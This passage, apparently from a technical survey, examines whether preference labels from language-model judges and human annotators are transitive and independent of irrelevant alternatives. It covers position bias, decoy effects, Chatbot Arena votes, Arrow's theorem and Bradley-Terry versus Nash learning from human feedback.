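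Wang and colleagues put the two questions in random order, which means a strong position bias can produce nearly as many cycles as coin-tossing, and they did not correct the cycle rate for this bias. When they left out the six models with the strongest bias, they still found a correlation of −0.60, but the correlation between the models' ranks was no longer significant. In a second experiment, models chose between work tasks from 44 occupations. Position bias was often stronger, and among the 13 models without a strong bias the correlation was −0.25, which could easily be chance. For work tasks, much of the apparent trend may therefore be a decline in position bias.

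Even the trend for questions need not mean that cyclic preferences become rarer. More capable models also had stronger preferences, and a judge with a stable order makes fewer errors when its preferences are strong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if each option beats the next one down 70 per cent of the time, about 15 per cent of triples are cyclic. If it wins 90 per cent of the time, 2 per cent are. Each model judged each pair only once, with random sampling, so the cycle rate includes ordinary error.

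Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because they consider a model incoherent whether its cycles come from position bias or from its preferences. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit the model's choices, but less helpful for deciding what its labels measure. Swapping the options can reveal a ranking hidden by a constant position bias, but only if the model has such a ranking.

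### Reasoning before the verdict

One might expect a judge to be more consistent if it reasons before it answers. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. They tested ten models on three tasks, and asking for reasoning first lowered transitivity in 29 of the 30 cases and left it unchanged in the other. Four of the models had these results when judging the coherence of summaries:

| Judge | No cycle among five, direct | No cycle among five, after reasoning | Agreement with people, direct | Agreement with people, after reasoning |
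|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.1% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| Phi-3-medium | 96.2% | 82.3% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 93.1% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 74.9% |

If errors were independent, Mistral's drop would correspond to a rise in its error rate from under 1 per cent to about 7. Yet agreement with people barely changed for most of these judges, and DeepSeek's improved. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a model to apply different standards to different pairs, much as people may construct a preference from whatever the comparison brings to mind. The direct verdicts may also have only looked orderly, because position bias can raise the score on this test. Reasoning that weakened the bias would then lower the score.

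That second explanation cannot account for a similar result with GPT-4-Turbo, because Xu and colleagues averaged over both orders. On their closely matched set, reasoning raised the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders from about 60 to 71 per cent, but the number of cycles also rose, from 23 to 47.

All but one of those 47 cycles involved a verdict that changed with the order of the answers. Where all three verdicts were stable, there was one cycle in 301 instructions, compared with one in 217 without reasoning. This suggests that the cycles are a side effect of averaging the two orders. A model that has written out its reasons may be almost certain of its verdict, so if it reaches opposite verdicts in the two orders, the average will be close to one half and tiny differences will decide which answer wins. Reasoning with a checklist of criteria produced more cycles among stable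 verdicts, five in 268, but that is still under 2 per cent.

These results come from older models that were instructed to reason, and they may not apply to models trained to reason. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with questions, the models that reasoned at least some of the time had less position bias. Between two equally attractive questions, they would pick the one in their favoured position about 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 79 per cent for models that did not reason. But the reasoning models were also mostly the more capable ones, and Wang and colleagues did not test the same model with and without reasoning, so their results cannot show what reasoning itself does to cycles.

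### Orderly rankings and incoherent amounts

A judge can rank options without a single cycle and still give inconsistent answers about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model read a short description of a person's priorities, such as low fares or short trips, and answered two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels:

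- What is the most this person would pay for the item?
- Given two items with prices, how much would the second price have to change to make the person indifferent?

If one dollar value U for each item lies behind all the answers, the answer to the second question should be

(U(second) − price of second) − (U(first) − price of first)

Suppose two hotel rooms are worth $150 and $240 to someone and cost $100 and $170. The first leaves her $50 better off and the second $70, so the second could cost $20 more and still be as good a deal for her as the first.

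Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times, in separate conversations, averaged the answers, and found the dollar values that best fitted the averages. Averaging more answers reduces random variation but does not remove a lasting disagreement between questions. For every model, the remaining misfit was too large to be chance. This was true in all nine combinations of item type and description for five models, and in four for Qwen 3.6 27B. The typical misfit was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels, although the hotel test was harder to fit because it had fewer adjustable values.

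Two narrower tests show where the conflict arises. The path test uses only direct comparisons, and checks the answer for A and B against the sum of the answers along a path from A to B through another offer. The format test compares the same direct answer with the amount implied by the separate valuations of A and B. A reversal occurs when these two methods favour different offers and both results differ significantly from zero at the 95 per cent level.

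| Model | Path: amounts differ | Path: reversals | Format: amounts differ | Format: reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

About 5 per cent of comparisons would show a difference by chance, so Qwen's path result is no evidence of inconsistency. It is not good evidence of consistency either, because Qwen had the largest misfit on flights and hotels, and its answers may have varied too much for small conflicts to be detected.

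Every model was inconsistent more often across formats than along paths. The reversals across formats are like those of people who choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Each model showed these reversals in one to six of 48 comparisons, so the two formats usually favoured the same offer or did not clearly favour different ones, even when the amounts conflicted.

The path test also does not count cycles. Let a positive amount mean that the second offer is better:

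| A to M | M to B | Sum | Direct answer, A to B | Ranking from the three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$20 | +$20 | +$40 | +$25 | B, M, A |
| +$10 | −$4 | +$6 | −$5 | M, A, B |

In the first row, the sum differs from the direct answer by $15, but all three answers fit one ranking. In the second row, the sum puts B above A, while the direct answer puts A above B. There is still no cycle, because M beats both. Transitivity depends only on which offer is better in each pair, while a common dollar scale also requires the amounts to add up.

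The conflicts grew with the number of steps in the path. Ford and colleagues divided four gradual changes, in floor area or travel time, into as many as 16 steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap between the sum and the direct answer rose from 8 per cent of the price with two steps to 36 per cent with 16. A model that rounds up each small difference would produce such a gap without misordering any two neighbouring offers.

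The tests assume that an extra dollar in price always makes an offer exactly one dollar worse. Someone with a firm limit on her rent could break that rule without being confused. The prices people give often conflict with their choices too, and Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models are less consistent than the people they would answer for.

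## Whether a third option may change the verdict on a pair

Most of the judges described so far compared two options at a time, so we cannot tell from their verdicts whether a third option would have changed them. Luce's condition holds that the odds of choosing A over B are the same whatever other options are available. Pairwise data can test only one part of it, the product rule, which also holds in the Bradley-Terry model. Under this rule, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. A judge whose pairwise verdicts break the rule violates Luce's condition, but a third option might still change the verdicts of a judge who follows it.

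### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's condition in 1960 with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers retold with buses. Suppose half the commuters in a town drive and half take the blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical apart from its colour. Luce's condition keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus even, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option must get a third of the commuters. A third of the drivers would have to give up their cars because of a coat of paint. More plausibly, the drivers keep driving and the passengers divide between the buses:

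| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | |
| After, by Luce's condition | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, more plausibly | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, the odds of choosing the car over the blue bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1. This is the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its choices from the option it resembles. But nobody has changed her mind about cars and buses, so a group can violate Luce's condition without any member reversing a preference.

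Similar options can also violate the product rule when people choose only between pairs. If the red bus is a minute faster than the blue one, each still attracts about half the commuters when the only alternative is the car. The product rule therefore predicts roughly even odds between the buses, but almost everyone picks the red one. Birnbaum's example of a traveller choosing between Paris and Rome, with or without an extra dollar, shows the same pattern.

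### Decoys and compromises

A third option can also help the option it resembles. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, describe a choice between nurses in which two kinds of experience are equally important. Applicants A, B and C come from their example, and D is a variation that they also tested:

| Applicant | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
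|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C | 2 years | 5 years |
| D | 1 year | 8 years |

C is worse than A in both respects, but has more experience of patient care than B. There is no reason to hire C when A is available. Yet adding a decoy like C can make people more likely to choose A, which is called the attraction effect. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, presented it as a violation of regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular. Regularity is weaker than Luce's condition, and adding the red bus does not violate it, because neither the car nor the blue bus becomes more popular.

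Adding D would produce a compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989. Applicant A would fall between B and D, and people tend to favour the middle option.

A simple rule analysed in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) can produce the first effect. The rule adds up each option's ranks on the separate attributes and picks the option with the lowest total. With only A and B available, each is first on one attribute and second on the other, so they tie. Adding C pushes B down to third on patient care but leaves A's ranks unchanged, so A wins with a total of 3 to B's 4. The rule cannot produce the compromise effect, because A would be second on both attributes and each extreme option would be first on one and third on the other, giving all three a total of 4. Someone can follow this rule without making a mistake and still reach a verdict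 on A and B that depends on C.

The attraction effect is less general than the early experiments suggested. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it does not usually appear when people taste a drink instead of reading a number for its quality, or see a photograph of a hotel room instead of a rating. Trendl and colleagues tested it with films in 2021 and found no effect. In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson replies that nobody should expect the effect when people care more about something else or are unlikely to notice that the decoy is worse. He adds that it often appears in well-designed studies where price is one of the attributes. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022) note in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* that people also show a weaker version of the effect when they judge the size of shapes, so numbers are not essential.

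An annotator who reads three long answers may not notice that one is worse than another in every respect. Decoys are therefore a more plausible problem when a form reduces each answer to a few scores than when people read the answers.

Older language models showed the attraction effect when choosing between job candidates described by such scores. Valkanova and Yordanov had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six jobs and averaged the results over every order of the candidates. The decoy made its target more likely to win in every case except GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer, and even there a decoy with the same degree as the target had an effect. Warning the models about decoys did not eliminate the effect. GPT-4 also tended to favour the middle candidate when the third candidate was like D.

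These choices were close to ties by design. If the two kinds of experience are equally important, A and B are equally good nurses, and a recruiter can pick either without making a mistake. The label "A over B" is still misleading, because it suggests that A is better when the two are equal under the hospital's own rule.

### Votes between near-copies

Language models come in families whose members are much more alike than a car and a bus. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used them to test the product rule on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 129 models. They added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry model:

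log-odds(i over j) = k × (s_i − s_j)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A larger k means that votes between two models are more one-sided than their scores imply. Bakshi and colleagues assigned every pair to a category before looking at any votes:

| Relation | k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes | k, 2023–24, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 | 1.19 |
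| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 | 1.06 |

With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55 per cent becomes 57, and 70 per cent becomes 76. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against opponents they shared implied 60.3 per cent.

The first two columns of multipliers leave out ties, which matters because voters called a tie in 44 per cent of comparisons between versions and 35 per cent of those between unrelated models. The last column shows that the treatment of ties changes the size of the effect for versions but does not eliminate it. The effect also does not seem to come from launch dates, since unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

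Correlated impressions in Thurstone's model could explain this. When a judge compares two similar models, the fluctuations they share cancel, so small differences in quality decide more of the votes. If the impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. In the newer data, votes were more decisive between models whose answers had more similar wording, and family labels added almost nothing after allowing for wording. In the older data, family labels still mattered after allowing for wording.

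The ranking of models still has no cycles, because the model with the higher score wins more than half the votes whatever the value of k. Weak stochastic transitivity therefore holds, but strong stochastic transitivity can fail. If a new version of a model scores 0.5 above the old one, and the old one scores 0.1 above an unrelated rival, the new version beats the old one 66 per cent of the time but beats the weaker rival only 65 per cent of the time. Correcting for the multipliers barely changed the leaderboard, since about 89 per cent of votes were between unrelated models. No related pair swapped places.

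### What pooled votes reveal about one judgment

Chatbot Arena's scores combine votes from many people on many prompts, and pooling can break the product rule even if it holds for every prompt. Suppose a new version, an old version and a rival have strengths of 9, 3 and 1 on coding prompts, and 3, 1 and 9 on essay prompts. On each prompt, judges choose in proportion to these strengths, exactly as Luce's condition requires. If half the prompts are of each kind, the results are:

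| | Coding | Essays | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New beats old | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| New beats rival | 90% | 25% | 57.5% |
| Old beats rival | 75% | 10% | 42.5% |

The product rule, applied to the last two rows of pooled results, predicts that the new version beats the old one 65 per cent of the time. The observed rate is 75 per cent.

The same pooling creates an apparent menu effect. When only the new version and the rival are available, the rival gets 42.5 per cent of all choices and the new version 57.5, so the pooled odds of the rival against the new version are 0.74. When the old version is added, the rival gets 38.5 per cent and the new version 46.2, so the odds rise to 0.83. The old version appears to have taken votes mostly from the new one, but the odds between the rival and the new version on each prompt have not changed.

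Bakshi and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving each model a separate score for each of 20 topics. The multipliers did not shrink, but topics this broad can still contain very different prompts. A preference label usually compares two answers to one prompt, so the more relevant test would compare verdicts within prompts. Bakshi and colleagues attempted this test with human judgments of summaries. They estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for two summaries by the same model, but only 1.02 in the training portion of the data alone, and they consider the result inconclusive.

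They also tested larger menus directly. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four language-model judges made 138,400 choices of the best answer from two or three anonymous ones. The test compares two menus of three answers. Both contain an answer from one model and an answer from an unrelated outsider. The third answer comes from a relative of the first model in one menu, and from another unrelated model of similar strength in the other. If the relative takes votes mainly from the first model, the outsider's odds against that model should be higher in the menu with the relative.

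Pooled over prompts, they were higher for all four judges. The average shift in log-odds was 0.10 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.16), which would turn an even contest between the outsider and the twin into 52.5 against 47.5. Within single prompts, the average was only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09). GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 each had a clear shift of 0.12, while the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 were slightly negative and could easily be zero. Related models also tended to do well on the same prompts, as in the example with coding and essays, so pooling probably explains part of the effect.

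There is even less evidence from people. In PRISM, where participants rated up to four answers on one screen, Bakshi and colleagues found a clear shift for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. These results are compatible with a small similarity effect on individual judgments by some judges. They do not show that a near-copy often changes which of two answers a judge prefers, because a shift of 0.12 can reverse the more likely verdict only when the two answers were almost equally likely to be preferred.

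### Replacing the third answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested for reversals. They had two Llama 3 models judge answers A and B together with a third answer, then replaced the third answer with a different one. A and B stayed in the same order. The models reversed their verdict on A and B this often:

| Judge | Third answer shown last | Third answer shown first |
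|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often the verdict changed when the menu stayed the same. Independent errors at rates of about 4 to 9 per cent would be enough to produce all these reversals, but would not by themselves explain why reversals were more common when the third answer came first. One possible reason is that these models process text from left to right, so a third answer that comes last can affect what the model does afterwards but not how it processes A and B.

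When the models judged only how well the answers followed instructions, the reversal rates were between 6.0 and 14.6 per cent. Replacing a third answer cannot change which of the other two follows the instructions better, so unless A and B were tied, at least one verdict in each reversal was wrong.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured how much verdicts vary when the list of options stays the same. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability to each option. The model classified customers' requests and news articles. Each item had a correct label, so the results do not directly concern preferences.

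Every kind of added option changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival by more than ordinary variation would, even off-topic labels that received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability. On the two sets of customer requests, those off-topic labels typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23. A shift of 0.2 changes a probability of 70 per cent to about 66 or 74 per cent. On the banking requests, adding an ordinary option changed Jev's top choice 5 to 6 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent when Rajput and colleagues only repeated the question.

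They also added a paraphrase of the strongest wrong label, which serves as the red bus. The correct label's average probability was 0.656 before the addition. Luce's condition predicts a fall to about 0.49, while Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects predicts no change, because the paraphrase competes only with the original wording. The probability fell to 0.640, close to Tversky's prediction, but the paraphrase received only about a third of the wrong label's share, instead of the half it would get as a perfect substitute.

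An option that merely resembled the wrong label also lowered that label's probability, so Jev showed the similarity effect where the recruiters had shown attraction. The same kind of resemblance can therefore help an option in one setting and hurt it in another, which makes a general correction for third options difficult. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) reports another shift in Laya, a similar model. Each doubling of the number of options raised the log-odds of the correct label over a fixed rival by between 0.24 and 2.07, depending on the task and model version. In Jev, a long list of off-topic options had the opposite effect.

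A developer can enforce menu independence by scoring each option separately. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each label, the other options had almost no effect on the scores. But choosing the label with the highest score gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than letting Jev choose from the list. Listing the options together evidently improved Jev's choices, though it also made the odds between them less stable.

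Better models may not solve the problem. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium product after a sentence about the purchase, such as whether the buyer was paying with a gift card or from a bank account. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably less sensitive to such sentences. There were always two products, so the study tests the effect of context but not of a third option. Some of the sentences also gave relevant information. Models chose the premium product much more often when the buyer described the purchase as a treat, which is a reasonable response to what the buyer wants.

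### When a third option is irrelevant

A third option can reveal something about the other two, even if it is not worth choosing itself. Suppose a judge prefers business plan A to plan B, then reads a badly written plan C, which mentions that a competitor has just halved its prices. She realises that A would fail at the new price and switches to B. B was already the better plan before she read C, so requiring her to keep her first verdict would preserve her mistake. The same goes for the diner who learns about the cook from the frog's legs on the menu.

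If a third option supplies information, that information still counts after the option is gone, as when the frog's legs sell out. A researcher can therefore test for distraction by removing the option. If a recruiter chooses nurse A over nurse B only while C is among the applicants, C has probably distracted him, since A's and B's experience was already on the page. Valkanova and Yordanov ran a similar test by adding candidates who could not be hired because they had no work permit. Some of these candidates still shifted the models' choices, though less consistently than the ordinary decoys did.

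When a pair has a correct answer, useful information from an added option should improve accuracy. Adding one option barely changed Jev's accuracy, which was 85.5 per cent without it and 85.3 to 86.1 per cent with it. Adding 253 mostly off-topic options lowered accuracy from 85.3 to 81.4 per cent. Most of the shifts in Jev's odds were therefore probably not responses to useful information.

Reports of what someone prefers are harder to check, because the available options can affect a preference without giving the person any new information. Sen's polite guest takes a different slice when a larger one is available, and she would defend both choices. A recruiter who learned that the presence of a third candidate, C, had led him to favour A would probably not defend that influence. A label meant to report what someone would prefer on reflection should therefore exclude C's effect on the recruiter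 but include the larger slice's effect on the guest.

Some datasets derive pairwise labels from rankings of several answers and discard the rest of the ranking. If one ranking puts A above B with C present, and another puts B above A with D present, the resulting labels appear to violate asymmetry. But each label may be accurate for the set of answers the judge saw, or the judge may have learned something from D that changed the verdict. Investigating which explanation is right requires a record of all the answers in each ranking.

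## Whether labels pooled from many people should be transitive

A preference dataset usually combines the judgments of many people, so its labels can form a cycle even if each person has a transitive order and reports it without error. This is Condorcet's paradox. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The cycle is possible because no voter belongs to all three majorities.

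A cycle in pooled preference labels is therefore no evidence that anyone made a mistake. Reversing one of the three labels would make them transitive, but it would also record one voter's preference as the group's. If the labels are instead about a standard, such as which answer is more accurate, the voters' disagreement already shows that someone is wrong, and the cycle shows that at least one majority is wrong.

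### Which patterns consistent voters can produce

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that voters with transitive rankings can produce any pattern of pairwise majorities. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) describes his method, which adds two voters for each pair. If the pattern has A over B, one voter ranks A first, B second and the other options after them in any order. The second voter ranks the other options first, in the reverse order, and then A and B. Both prefer A to B, and they cancel out on every other pair. For the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A, this gives six voters, two with each of the rankings in Condorcet's three-voter example.

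The method needs 90 voters for ten options, but much smaller groups can often produce the same pattern. According to *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026), three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. Five voters can produce every pattern on up to twelve options, but not every pattern on 22. So if five annotators compare every pair of twelve answers, no combination of the 66 majority results would prove that any annotator was inconsistent.

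If everyone is consistent, the three majorities in a cycle average at most two thirds, by the triangle inequality. So if 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, 80 per cent B to C and 80 per cent C to A, some of them must have cyclic preferences. Four consistent annotators can't produce a cycle of three majorities, because each majority would need at least three of the four, which is more than two thirds.

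These tests assume that the same people judge every pair. If a different person labels each pair, a cycle may come entirely from differences between people, and the labels alone can't show whether any of them was inconsistent. If a dataset records who gave each label, researchers can check each annotator separately, provided that she judged enough overlapping pairs.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting on pairs is only one way to combine rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, for more than two options, no method meets all of these conditions:

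- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Independence requires a method to decide each pair separately, and the results may not form a consistent ranking. If a method treats all voters alike and all options alike, then when three voters split two to one, it must always side with the majority, always side with the minority or always declare a tie. The first two policies produce a cycle for Condorcet's voters. The third fails if two voters rank ABC and one ranks CAB. A then ties with C, and C ties with B, so a ranking would have to tie A with B, but all three voters prefer A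 to B. Arrow's theorem also covers methods that give some voters more influence than others.

The Borda count avoids cycles by giving up independence. With three options, it gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. With Condorcet's voters, every option gets three points, so A and C tie. If the voters rank BAC, CAB and BCA instead, C gets three points and A gets two, although each voter ranks A against C as before.

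Another option is to require transitivity only for strict preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Allan Gibbard's proof that every remaining method gives a veto to each member of some set of people. The group prefers A to B whenever everyone in that set does, and never when someone in it prefers B to A. If everyone has a veto, the method keeps the unanimous labels and records a tie for every other pair, so Condorcet's voters would produce three ties.

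The first condition may also be unnecessary, because people's rankings sometimes have a common structure. For example, if an odd number of people each have an ideal length for an answer and always prefer the answer closer to it, their majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

### How likely majority cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when a reward that gives each response a single score can represent a group's preferences. They require only that, in each pair, the response preferred by a majority has the higher score. If no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle, because those preferences then rank the responses and the scores can follow that ranking.

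With three responses, about 6 per cent of all possible mixtures of the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of responses n grows, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain. For three or more labelers, Liu and colleagues prove that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The proof assumes that each labeler has a strict ranking and that the rankings are independent random draws. In one version, every ranking is equally likely. In the other, each labeler fills her ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. These weights must stay between fixed limits, and the constants depend on the limits and on the number of labelers.

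In the first version, cycles become very likely as the number of responses grows, as a rough calculation shows. Three labelers with random rankings have a 1 in 18 chance of producing a cycle on any three responses. Thirty responses contain ten separate sets of three, and the chance that none has a cycle is (17/18)^10, or 56 per cent. With 300 responses, that chance falls to 0.3 per cent.

However, a single cycle is enough for this result. The share of sets of three responses that contain a cycle stays at 1 in 18 as the number of responses grows, so a reward could still get most pairs right.

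The second version is also weaker evidence against rewards than it seems. All the labelers draw their rankings using the same weights, so in the whole population, the share of people who prefer one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model. A reward therefore represents the population perfectly, and the cycles appear only because the sample of labelers is small. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, adding enough labelers would remove the cycles. Cycles that remain in a large population must have another cause, such as groups whose rankings differ in the way Condorcet's voters' do.

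### Fitting one score per answer

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit Bradley-Terry scores to the labels and then train the model to produce answers with high scores. The scores always rank the answers, even if the labels contain cycles.

If the dataset contains every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's average predicted win rate equal to its average observed win rate. A higher score raises all of an answer's predicted win rates, so answers with higher average observed win rates get higher scores. The Borda count gives the same order.

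That order can conflict with the majority. In an example from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to their preferences gives these predictions:

| Pair | Share of people | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
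| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated 2,048 comparisons from such a population and used them to train a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour. When the data contained only red and blue, the trained model almost always answered blue. When they added green, it almost always answered red, although the population's preferences between red and blue had not changed.

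This example has no cycle, since majorities prefer blue to red and red to green. Scores of 3 for blue, 2 for red and 1 for green would represent these majorities correctly. The Bradley-Terry fit does not produce this order because it also depends on the size of each majority, and red's unanimous win over green outweighs its narrow loss to blue.

One argument for average win rate is that red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people in five. But it makes the winner depend on which other answers someone happened to include. When the majorities do form a cycle, the winner also depends on which pairs people compare. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that if Condorcet's voters never compare A with C, the fitted scores put A first. By the same reasoning, B comes first if they never compare A with B.

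### Mixing answers

A developer can keep the cycles in the labels and train a model to vary its answers, instead of forcing the labels into an order. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) starts from the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. Its goal is a policy, a set of probabilities for giving each answer, whose answers are preferred at least half the time against those of any other policy. Such a policy always exists. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose an answer and try to have theirs preferred.

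For Condorcet's voters, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, it ties when it also gives A, wins a third of the time with B and wins two thirds of the time with C:

1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/2

The result is the same against B and C. If the policy answered A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, its win rate against a rival that always answered C would be only 46 per cent.

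Social choice theorists had already studied this solution, which they call maximal lotteries. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates maximal lotteries if people who are indifferent choose at random. In their simulations, when the preferences formed a cycle, a model trained with Nash learning returned each colour about 33 per cent of the time, while a model trained the ordinary way returned only green. The Nash-trained model also kept answering blue when they added green to the earlier example. They cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions.

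If one response beats every other by a majority, the policy always gives that response, even if the others form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the policy mixes responses exactly when no such winner exists. Under the assumptions of their cycle theorem, a winner becomes steadily less likely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labelers, the probability of a winner falls roughly as 1/√n.

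### What mixing costs

A model that mixes answers may respond differently to two people who ask the same question, which Pásztor and colleagues consider undesirable where users need consistent answers. Mixing also does not satisfy the majority on any one occasion, since two of Condorcet's three voters would prefer another answer to whichever one they receive.

Mixing also doesn't give each group its share. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, note that with only two answers, both Nash learning and ordinary training always give the more popular one, however small its lead. A tiny change in opinion can then reverse the model's behaviour completely. When there is a cycle, the probabilities can also fail to follow the sizes of the groups. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank ABC, 35 per cent BCA and 25 per cent CAB. By Pásztor and colleagues' formula, the policy answers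 A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent, so the second-largest group gets its favourite least often.

Kim and colleagues also point out that an answer can become less likely when people rank it higher. Suppose 40 per cent rank ABC, 30 per cent BCA, 20 per cent CAB and 10 per cent CBA. The policy gives A half the time. If the last group moves A above B, its ranking becomes CAB, and the probability of A falls to 40 per cent. This happens because C, which beats A, now matters more, while B has become a weaker rival to A.

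Giving each group's favourite in proportion to the group's size would avoid these two problems, but pairwise labels don't contain enough information to do it. If half the people rank the options ABC and half CBA, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them BAC and half CAB, but the favourites are then B and C instead of A and C.

Pásztor and colleagues propose an alternative that need not be random. One policy answers first, and a second sees that answer and tries to improve on it. With the 40, 35 and 25 per cent groups, the first policy gives A, whose worst defeat is narrower than B's or C's. The second replaces A with C, C with B and B with A, so a user who keeps asking for another answer sees all three within three tries. With three equal groups, independent random draws would show her favourite within three tries only 70 per cent of the time.

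### Separating order from cycles

A preference model can also include both a ranking and cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a cyclic term to the usual difference in scores. In its simplest form, this term places the answers on a circle:

log-odds(i over j) = r(i) − r(j) + k × sin(angle from i to j)

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the expression, so the model predicts the same preference whichever answer comes first. If k is 1 and three answers have equal scores r and lie 120 degrees apart, each beats the next 70 per cent of the time, which makes a cycle. Raising one answer's score by 1 lets it beat both others, which removes the cycle.

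On RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four answers, the combined model did slightly better than plain scores. It scored 57.63 against 55.93 when built on Gemma-2B, and 70.95 against 70.10 when built on Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are weak evidence of cyclic preferences. Several of the test's categories, such as mathematics and factual accuracy, use standards that should rank the answers without cycles. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their cyclic term may capture part of the ordinary ranking. Removing single components of the model changed its score by between -1.14 and +0.58 points, so differences of about a point may depend heavily on design details.

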